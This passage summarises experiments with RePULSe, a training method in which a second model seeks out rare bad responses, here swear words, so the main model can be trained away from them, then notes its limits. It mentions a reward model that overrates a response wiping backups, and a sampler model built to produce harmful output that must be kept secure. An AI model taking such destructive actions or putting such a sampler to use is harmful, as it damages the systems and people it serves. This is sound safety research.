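The first test of RePULSe used a small model that added at most two tokens to a single prompt, so the exact probability of a swear word or similar term could be calculated. With ordinary training, this probability fell quickly and then levelled off. RePULSe brought it much lower, with almost the same average reward. In models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters, RePULSe also gave a better trade-off between average performance and bad responses, even though the policy received half as many updates. The advantage may depend on training for long enough, since with weaker drift penalties RePULSe did worse than ordinary training with twice as many updates.

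RePULSe still needs good weights, because it relies on the reward model to identify bad responses. If the reward model overrates wiping the backups, training won't steer the second model toward responses that wipe them. The developer also has to keep the second model secure, since its purpose is to produce harmful output.
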